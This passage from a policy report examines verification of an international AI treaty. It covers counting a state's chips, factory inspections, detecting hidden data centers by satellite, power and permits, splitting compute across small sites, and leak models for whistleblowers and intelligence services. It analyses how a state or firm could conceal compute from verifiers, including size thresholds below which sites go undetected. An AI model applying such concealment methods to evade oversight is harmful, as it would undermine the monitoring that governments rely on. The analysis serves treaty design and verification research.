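| US officials, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | Advanced AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 | At most about 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei accelerators made in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei accelerators made in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Gulf News | Huawei dies for 2026, including stock | Up to 1.6 million |
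| IDC, cited by Baptista and Pan | Huawei accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 |
| IDC, cited by Baptista and Pan | All accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 2 million |
| TrendForce, cited by Global Times | High-end AI chips shipped in China, all of 2026 | 5 million |

None of these estimates comes close to 3% accuracy. Inspectors inside the factories would do much better than outside analysts, but they would be starting from a very poor baseline.

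Imports are still large. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of the accelerators in IDC's count for the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. IDC didn't say which models these were or whether it had counted smuggled chips. They would supply about 678,000 H100-equivalents if all were H200s, but only about 100,000 if all were H20s, a much weaker model that Nvidia designed for China. The smuggled chips that Epoch AI thinks had reached China by the end of 2025 equal about three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

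Chinese firms also use chips abroad, which belong in another country's balance. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators in Malaysia through a cloud company there.

### Counting the inputs

If a verifier can't reliably count a state's chips, it can still count the things the state has to buy to make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one register of the components critical for making advanced chips and another of each factory's output and sales. The first register is more useful against a state evader, because many of its entries would come from companies in other countries.

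The scarcer an input is, the more tightly it limits how many chips a state could have made. A 910C with the stockpiled memory needs eight stacks of HBM. If a state had only 3 million such stacks (an illustrative number), it could make at most 375,000 of these accelerators, whatever yield it reported. Wafers give a much looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while even millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 wafers.

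A ceiling on the total can make diversion harder, even though it doesn't show where the chips went. Suppose a state wanted the illustrative 30,000 H100-equivalents from accelerators that contain only Chinese HBM. Huawei's best such model, the 950DT, has about half the performance of an H100, so the state would need about 60,000, a quarter of the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026. A shortage that large would be much harder to hide than one of 3% of all production. The state could use 950PRs instead, but their slower memory makes them less suitable for many jobs.

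A state may also prefer foreign chips for a secret project because they are easier to work with. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's accelerators but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. A state that chooses foreign chips has to buy or smuggle them, so the seller's records matter again.

Foreign suppliers will become less useful to a verifier as China replaces them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smuggling and Chinese suppliers. Lithography machines last longer, and they need parts, software updates and repairs, which ought to give the manufacturer some idea of where they are and how heavily they are used. But the House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories have upgraded older machines with second-hand components and outside engineers.

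Export controls reduce the number of chips that a state can get, but they also push it to buy from its own factories, whose sales no outsider records. A verifier that cared only about keeping the balance accurate would prefer the state to import all its accelerators. That would be a poor reason to sell them, but the controls do make any later agreement harder to verify.

### What inspectors could check in a factory

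The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication and halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. It would also let the treaty's council limit annual production, so that no country builds up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a factory has stayed within a limit on the number of chips it makes and made only authorized designs.

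In practice, this could involve several checks:

- Inspectors count the wafers entering the production line and compare the number with deliveries of blank wafers.
- They compare the circuits on a sample of dies with the approved design.
- The factory keeps its rejected dies until inspectors have counted them and retested a sample.
- At the packaging plant, inspectors check that the memory used matches the number of finished accelerators, and enter each serial number in the registry.
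- They interview the staff, a method that Scher and Thiergart expect to work for claims about chip production.

Counting the rejects would help most, because the verifier would no longer have to rely on an estimate of the yield. Each wafer holds a known number of dies, so the working dies and the rejects have to add up to that number. A state that understated its yield to hide, say, 30,000 accelerators would have too few rejects to show. But factories guard their yields as trade secrets, which gives a state a respectable reason to refuse the count.

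Access is a problem even for much simpler checks. Members of Congress wrote in a letter quoted by the House committee that American visits to verify chipmaking equipment in China need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted. China's packaging industry is also spread over several large companies, so inspectors would need access to many plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly, though they expect this to change if smaller or simpler chips become enough for a violation. For now, a state is more likely to underreport what a known factory produces, or to start advanced production at a factory that outsiders consider ordinary. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics is preparing such a production line in Shanghai, with equipment from suppliers that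 Reuters didn't identify.

### Is the period of concentrated supply ending?

Hardware-based governance is practical because so few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari argues that verifiers have limited time because this concentration is already ending, while the most important on-chip mechanisms are still years from wide use. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

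Chinese state media offer evidence for dispersal. Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm MetaX began mass-producing an AI chip in May using an entirely domestic process. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) quotes a lithography company saying its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. Both are company claims, with no independent check or yield figures. The lithography company was also promoting a "dry" machine, a type that prints coarser patterns than the machines behind SMIC's best chips. An economist quoted in the September article concedes that advanced manufacturing is still a key area where China lags.

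Epoch AI's forecast supports Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at its current class of process until at least the end of the decade, and Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines to arrive only after 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even in an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

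However, a small share of the world's supply can be more than enough for an evader. One percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents. A state producing that many in a year, without any foreign memory, would make the illustrative 30,000 in eleven days. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents and would need less than a day to make 30,000. A verifier who knew that output to within 3% would have a margin of error of at least 360,000.

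Ansari is probably right about projects the size of the illustrative order, and Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about the largest ones. Foreign suppliers can still prevent China from matching the biggest American clusters, and their records would probably reveal a secret attempt. But they can no longer stop China from making 30,000 H100-equivalents, and by 2028 they may have few records that would show whether it had done so. Those chips would need a place to run, and because they would be made domestically, they could lack any on-chip mechanism.

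Delay also makes the opening stock harder to establish. Inspectors will have to take largely on trust how many accelerators a state made before they arrived. If outsiders know Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents only to within 20%, an illustrative and rather optimistic margin, this year's production alone adds an uncertainty of 176,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the size of the illustrative order.

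## Can a state hide a large data center?

A state could probably hide a data center with 30,000 accelerators (the illustrative number), although no public test has involved a data center that a government was hiding. An undisguised site of that size is fairly easy to recognize from orbit. But outside researchers usually read about a data center before they look for it, and a state can keep information about the site from being published.

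### How much power and heat there is to hide

The accelerators use less than half of a data center's power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network equipment. At 1.5 kW per chip, the illustrative 30,000 chips would draw 45 MW. Cooling may add to this. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a site's peak power at 1.2 to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, which would bring the total to 54–63 MW.

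The Colossus data center in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has about 200,000 AI chips and a planned grid supply of 300 MW. That also works out to 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling. The site has gas turbines too, so it may use more power than the grid supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 30 MW uses a lower figure of about 1 kW per chip, from a data sheet for Nvidia's servers.

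Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Colossus 2, a later site in Memphis, has 946 MW of computing equipment and the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. That is about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, so the illustrative 30,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 26 MW before cooling. A state using its own, less efficient chips would need more.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A government can hide the chips indoors, but it still has to bring in tens of megawatts of power and remove the heat day and night. Even so, 45 MW is only about 4% of the 1,037 MW at the largest known AI data center, an Amazon site in Indiana.

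### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. It can estimate the site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. By its own analysis, its estimates of computing power made this way are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

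The method depends on recognizing the cooling equipment. Epoch AI calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon wasn't trying to hide its standard data centers, but they show no obvious fans, and one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Infrared cameras can detect the heat a data center gives off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stand out because its temperature stays in a narrow range all day. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat often reveals when a new site starts operating, days or weeks before any announcement, but SatVu sells the images. Its newest satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters across. That should be enough to show that a cooling plant is running, but many industrial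 plants also give off heat around the clock.

Electricity records have the same weakness. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes converting a site's energy use into a rough estimate of its computing. A data center draws a large, steady load, but smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines can also run steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

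Equipment orders can reveal a project before it uses any power. Besides chips, a data center needs transformers, generators, chillers and network switches, and Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports with what its declared sites require. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $12 billion to build per gigawatt of computing equipment, excluding the servers and network. The illustrative site would therefore cost about $540 million, spread over many suppliers. Most of this equipment also has ordinary uses, so a single order is weak evidence of a hidden data center.

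### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two sites with what companies and public bodies said about them. The first is a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. It will have about twice the power of the illustrative site.

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite picture from the day before shows the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also changed its schedule from opening in the third quarter of 2025 to finishing a first phase in December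 2026.

The earliest picture is the most relevant to a hidden site. It was taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows a few storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have been the start of almost any building project.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis. The analyst compared the size of a new substation there with an existing one and inferred that it would supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's figure. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 also helped catch a violation, showing 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. But this worked because somebody could fly over the site and compare the photographs with the permits, and a foreign verifier is unlikely to be able to do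 either at a military base.

Power estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 MW. If the owner added the illustrative 30,000 accelerators inside, the total would rise by only 45 MW, which is too little for a verifier to notice with estimates that imprecise. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting declared data centers during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, but the host state has to allow the visits.

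In both cases the analyst already knew where the site was. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers whose location is unknown, since even large ones can look like ordinary buildings. The study also mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so the illustrative site would be at the bottom of its range or just below it.

### How many data centers do outsiders find?

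Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of how many ordinary data centers outsiders can find. It opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing power (*AI data centers*). The estimate for November 6 was 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

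Coverage tripled in ten months, probably in large part because Epoch AI put more work into the search. The missing half isn't necessarily hidden. Most of the sites in the database are American, and Epoch AI prioritizes the largest ones. It says that many data centers below 100 MW, the size range of the illustrative site, are probably missing.

Epoch AI also needs chip sales data to estimate how much computing power exists, and therefore how much it has missed. That total is uncertain for a chip-making state, so a verifier might find a dozen sites there without knowing whether it had found nearly all of them or only half.

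The other result comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). The illustrative site is well above 10 MW. However, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they base their threshold on this one analysis and assume that nobody is hiding the building.

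Recognizing a data center in a sample is also much easier than searching a country for one. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is the hidden site. A program that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary buildings would produce about 200 false alarms, and one that wrongly flags 1% would produce about 2,000. Analysts could study 200 buildings closely, but inspectors could hardly demand to visit them all.

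### The records a firm leaves and a state can suppress

A firm can't easily build a 45 MW data center without telling anyone. It needs permits, a grid connection and contractors, and usually lenders and an insurer, and each of these leaves records. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may include the address, the owner, the number of buildings and blueprints. Grid operators and construction companies also mention large projects in their publications.

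Even a vague record greatly narrows the search. Epoch AI learned from the press that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. Its researchers looked through pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

A state can classify such records or never create them. It can put the accelerators on a military base or inside a large industrial plant, where heavy power use needs no explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers is therefore suspicious beside a small building but normal beside a large factory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other data centers, so even a known site could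 have an undeclared use.

| Evidence | What it can show | If a firm is hiding the site | If a state is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Construction, cooling units, generators, substations | Analysts can compare them with permits | Analysts may have no permits and no location to start from |
| Infrared | Steady heat from a running plant | The host state can send someone to look inside | The verifier has to ask for access |
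| Electricity records | A large, constant load | The utility or the host state can hand them over | The state can withhold them |
| Permits and construction records | Address, owner, size | Often public, and open to the police | Classified, or never created |
| Equipment orders | Purchases of power, cooling and network equipment | Suppliers and lenders have copies | Foreign suppliers know only what the state buys abroad |

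The firm's disadvantage depends on where it builds. Epoch AI notes that permit publication varies by local government, and a host state that wants to shelter a company can withhold everything listed in the table's middle rows.

A state that starts early has an advantage because it could finish its data center before anyone agrees to a treaty. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to build, and the Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite images are most useful during that period, because little changes on the outside once the site is running. But satellite companies keep old images, so a verifier who later gets a tip can still examine the construction.

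### Does hiding a site expose it in other ways?

Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on detecting facilities. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat is hard to mask. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they don't rule it out. The Federation of American Scientists recommends imagery as one element of verification and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own imagery team.

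Baker and colleagues are more skeptical. They class satellite images, and inspections of sites found through them, as supplements because a determined state could evade both even if the verifier used them well. Lennart Heim, one of those colleagues, and Konstantin Pilz had already argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips but thinks they allow rough estimates of capacity. Neither side expects images alone to find a hidden site.

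Baker and colleagues argue that satellite imagery is still useful because an evader who has to hide from it will spend more and involve more people than one who doesn't. Any of those people might talk or attract the attention of an intelligence service. A state that wanted an underwater data center, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one.

Teague and colleagues worked through this example for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and their results support the reply. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but the builder would need large pressure vessels. Making these takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. The builder would also need ships that can lay heavy power cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these exist worldwide. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships.

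Repairs would be an even bigger problem. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the 30,000 chips in this example would have one about every hour and 40 minutes. Many common faults, such as loose or dirty cable connections, must be fixed by hand. The owner would have to either keep sending boats to the site or install a lot of spare equipment.

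Once an underwater site was running, it would be hard to find. In most open coastal water, its heat would disperse before noticeably warming the surface. Microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect it, which would usually put them inside the state's territorial waters.

A state has easier options. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites much easier to maintain, and data centers that look like ordinary industrial buildings easier still. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have ways to detect underground construction, but a data center disguised as a factory needs no unusual construction. Its equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and nobody will wonder why people go to work there. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state may prefer one of these options, but argue that it would still cost more and involve more accomplices than building in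 the open.

That is probably true, but the difference could be small. A government can use military engineers and staff it has already vetted, and it may add the accelerators to a building it already owns. The reply is therefore convincing for the most exotic sites but much weaker for those a sensible government would choose.

Cost is also a weak deterrent for a state. At Epoch AI's prices, the illustrative site would cost about $1.7 billion, including the computing equipment. If concealment doubled the $540 million construction cost, the total would rise by roughly a third. That increase might end a company's project but, as with hardware attacks, might not deter a government.

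### Many small sites instead of one

An evader could also spread its accelerators over many sites, but this makes training harder because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 survey, gives connection speeds of more than 400 gigabits per second within a data center and less than 10 between scattered machines.

For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it once takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 160 seconds at 10. At the slower speed, sites that had to send it every few seconds would spend nearly all their time waiting. If each site worked alone for an hour between exchanges, it would wait only about 4% of the time, but the sites' copies of the model would drift apart and training would become less effective. Researchers are trying to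 reduce this loss, and the survey mentions one method for models of up to 100 billion parameters.

Public training runs of this kind have used much smaller models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a 2025 run that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the early results promising mainly for models with a few billion. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained in one large cluster and released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 54 times as many as the model from the 2025 run. Parameter count is only a rough measure of the gap, because the amount of training data matters too.

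These runs may also understate what a state could do. Some relied on volunteers with slow connections and whatever hardware they owned. A government could connect a few sites of its own with dedicated fiber and use identical chips in all of them. It would then face problems more like those of a company that links several data centers, although delays over long distances would remain.

Splitting the chips among small sites makes the facilities harder to detect because small sites look ordinary. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. There are also far more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

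But more sites also give the verifier more chances to find one. Suppose imagery has a 30% chance of finding a single large site. If the chances of finding each smaller site are independent, splitting makes discovery less likely only when each of those chances is below the figure in the last column. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Sites | Accelerators at each | Power at each, before cooling | Chance of finding each site must be below |
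|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 45 MW | 30% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 7.5 MW | 5.8% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1.2% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.15 MW | 0.12% |

Clymer's program missed every site below 10 MW, so the evader might well meet the condition with six sites. The verifier would also gain less from finding one site, unless a shared supplier or network connection led to the others. A private evader would need a landlord and a power supply at each location, while a state could use buildings it already owns. Both would need more staff. That is why Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and chip accounting to work better than imagery against scattered clusters.

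An evader who can wait for better algorithms may not need to split the work. After two years, 3,750 accelerators might replace the illustrative 30,000. They would draw less than 6 MW before cooling, so even undisguised they would fall in the range where Clymer's program found nothing.

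## Can informants and intelligence services find what records and sensors miss?

Informants and intelligence services can find projects that records and sensors miss, because even a well-disguised data center needs people who know what it is. Nobody knows how often this would work. Success depends mostly on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to reveal it, and a state has more control over both than a firm does.

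### What each layer needs from the suspected party

The three personnel-based layers are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They differ most in how much help they need from the party under suspicion.

A verifier can open a hotline for whistleblowers without anyone's permission, but it is of little use to people whose employer films them at work or may have tampered with their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the suspected party regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier has secured, which requires the employer's cooperation. All visits last the same amount of time, so their length doesn't reveal who talked. At the office, employees can also compare their employer's declarations with what they know. A technician who has never heard of a violation might still notice that a declaration leaves out a server hall where he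 works.

Interviews can catch what people reveal unintentionally, such as inconsistencies in a false story. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews on neutral ground and guarantee the interviewees' safety, so a government would have to let its experts travel. They rate interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

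Intelligence services need no cooperation from the country they watch. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national services rather than through its own work. A country with weak services could rely on stronger ones. For example, it might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has an interest in catching the other.

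### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the named contributors to three frontier models from 2023 and 2024, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out many people who could report a hidden project, such as data center staff and suppliers. But a secret project that copied known methods could probably manage with fewer researchers than these companies, which were trying to build the best models they could.

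AI now does much of the coding, which should reduce the number further, but there is no good public estimate of by how much. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI can do all the engineering, because someone still has to lead the project, build and maintain the data center, and perhaps oversee the AI. Automated coding does little to reduce the other groups they say would know about an undeclared cluster, including the officials who ordered it, the suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

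Suppose a hidden project involves 300 researchers and engineers and 200 builders, suppliers and officials. If AI replaces nine-tenths of the researchers and engineers, 230 people still know about the project. To get down to 50, an evader would also have to do without most of the others, or keep them from understanding what they were working on.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An evader could remove this behavior, but the people who did so could themselves become informants.

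### A simple model of leaks

If each of n insiders independently exposes the project with yearly probability p, the chance of exposure within a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 500 insiders and a p of 0.5%, this probability is about 92%. It falls to about 22% if there are only 50 insiders or if p is only 0.05%, and to 2.5% if both are true. The table applies the same illustrative probabilities to teams of different sizes.

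| People who know | Exposed within a year if p = 0.5% | If p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Gemini's contributors) | 99.8% | 47% |
| 529 (Llama 3's contributors) | 93% | 23% |
| 287 (GPT-4's contributors) | 76% | 13% |
| 230 (the partly automated project) | 68% | 11% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |

Automation alone reduces the risk for the illustrative project from 92% to 68%, which is still high. Loyal staff help the evader more. If p were 0.05%, even the 1,254 people in the first row would have about a 50% chance of keeping the secret for a year.

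The verifier also has to hear about the project in time. During the 100 days of the illustrative training run, 500 insiders with a p of 0.5% would have only about a 50% chance of exposing it. But many of them would already have known about the project during construction, which takes much longer.

### How long secrets have lasted

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure p. Grimes took three exposed secrets, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

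| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Lowest p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

All three figures are below the illustrative 0.05%. A project with 500 insiders would have about a 12% chance of exposure in a year at the highest figure and 0.2% at the lowest.

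These are lower bounds, however, and they are low largely because Grimes used generous counts of the people who might have known, such as the National Security Agency's entire staff and the FBI's whole forensic staff. He did this deliberately to favor the secret-keepers. Only 28 people did the hair analysis at the center of the FBI scandal, and using 28 instead of 500 raises the lowest p to about 0.44%, close to the higher illustrative value. But the scientist who exposed the FBI hadn't taken part in the fraud, so a count of participants would leave out the person who talked. The right number is somewhere between these two counts, and the data don't show where.

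Grimes concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. That is hard to reconcile with his table, in which 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, at his lowest estimate of p. His conclusion is more convincing for the conspiracy theories he was mainly writing about, several of which would require hundreds of thousands of participants.

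Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so an average from exposed cases may make secrets look more fragile than they are. Hagen adds that a secret often has to last only until the plan has worked, and that people may not believe a leak. Disbelief matters for a verifier because the formula assumes that a single leak is enough. If the verifier believed and acted on only half of all leaks, the 92% in the illustrative case would fall to 71%.

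*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in its sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of the 30 reported it inside their own organization first. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing had lasted a median of three years, and in one case 38. The sample consists of famous cases in which someone eventually spoke up, so secrets in general may last longer. An evader who needs only a 100-day training run could finish well before a typical whistleblower had persuaded anyone to act.

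### Why leaks aren't independent

Insiders in the same project go through the same vetting and fear the same punishment, so they tend to be loyal or disloyal together. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that all 500 insiders have a p of 0.5% and that all have a p of 0.05%. The chance of exposure in the first year is then the average of 92% and 22%, or 57%. If the verifier had simply used the average p of 0.275% and treated the insiders as independent, it would have expected 75%. (These figures are illustrative.)

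A year without a leak also makes it more likely that the staff are the loyal kind. In this example, that probability rises from 50% to about 91%, and the chance of exposure in the second year falls to 29%. Grimes's model can't show this effect. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the same model, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the risk next year doesn't depend on how long the secret has lasted. Secrets that survive their first few years are probably safer than the model predicts.

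Dependence among potential informants can also help the verifier. If one person talks and comes to no harm, others may follow. Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret AI project may come to fear the AI itself, and an alarming experiment could frighten many of them at once.

### Firms and criminal groups

A firm can't stop its employees from leaving, and those who leave still know the secret. If a fifth of 500 employees leave each year and the firm replaces them, 1,000 people will know the secret after five years. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why n should include everyone who has ever known.

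The host state can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their tip. At those rates, if a court fined a firm $940 million, the illustrative price of 30,000 H100s, the informant would receive $94 million to $282 million. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI unless the penalties are very large, because a whistleblower may be giving up a lucrative career. The reward has to stay below the penalty, or a firm and an informant could agree to break the law, pay the penalty out of the reward and split the rest.

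Funding rewards from penalties works badly against a shell company, which has no assets to pay a penalty. The state would have to pay the reward from its own budget or offer an accomplice a lighter sentence. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit.

Money is probably not the main motive. At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to act partly on moral grounds, though only four had used a channel that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, and four received death threats. A criminal group can make such threats more credibly than a listed company, and it usually needs fewer people, so it would be harder to expose from within.

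But a criminal group has to find its people and chips first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters or customers to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to rent to one. After a few such cases, chip owners would have good reason to distrust a real offer. If, for illustration, each approach had a 2% chance of being reported, an evader who made 50 approaches would have a 64% chance of being reported before the project began. The same paper suggests looking for suspicious hiring and chip rentals in financial records, which police can get from a bank.

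### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers in 2026

The United States has been slow to pass a federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

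The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses or violations of federal AI law. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, but not company staff. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report violations of securities law, which could help an employee whose company had also misled its investors.

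Even if Congress passes the new bill, it may not cover many of the people who would notice missing chips, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia or a clerk at a shipping company, because they don't work for an AI company. It is also unclear whether breaking export rules would count as violating AI law. Beri and Baker recommend offering special visas to informants abroad, which would be especially useful in smuggling cases, where most witnesses live outside the United States.

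### States

A state can reduce p through vetting, isolation and surveillance, and it can reduce n by telling each person only what the job requires. The secured office that Baker and colleagues propose would be much less effective here, because a state wouldn't put the staff of an undeclared site on the list of visitors. The verifier could compare the list with published research and ask to see missing experts, but the state could refuse or send impostors. Baker and colleagues note that the impostors could themselves report the deception, but fear of reprisals against their families at home might deter them.

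Vetting doesn't stop all leaks. The National Security Agency appears in three of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, and a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work. However, 73% of the cases were American, and an American official who leaks can hope that a newspaper will publish the story and a court will hear the case. The sample therefore provides little evidence about leaks under governments that control the press and the courts.

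Specialists are harder to hide than ordinary staff. A state that wanted to break the protections on imported accelerators would need hardware security researchers, and there aren't many. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and said the few groups best at attacking hardware know each other. Another estimated at least 200 in Europe. A verifier could plausibly contact most of these researchers, but neither academic gave a figure for China.

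*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also recommends that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. A leader who planned to cheat could make the same declaration, but staff would then know that their orders broke the country's stated rules.

A state's main disadvantage is that it attracts rival intelligence services. They already watch its ministries, laboratories and armed forces, and a secret AI project would be among their most important targets. In the illustrative case, a state that cuts its insiders to 50 and p to 0.05% faces a 2.5% risk of a leak each year. If a rival service also has a 20% chance of finding the project each year, the combined risk is 22% a year, or about 71% over five years, if the chances are independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rival service. Foreign spies would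 rarely pay as much attention to a small firm's project, although the police in its host state partly make up for that lack of attention.

### Evidence that others can't see

An intelligence service may be certain of a violation and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. If it explains how it knows, it may lose the source, who may be killed. Without that explanation, other governments have to take its word.

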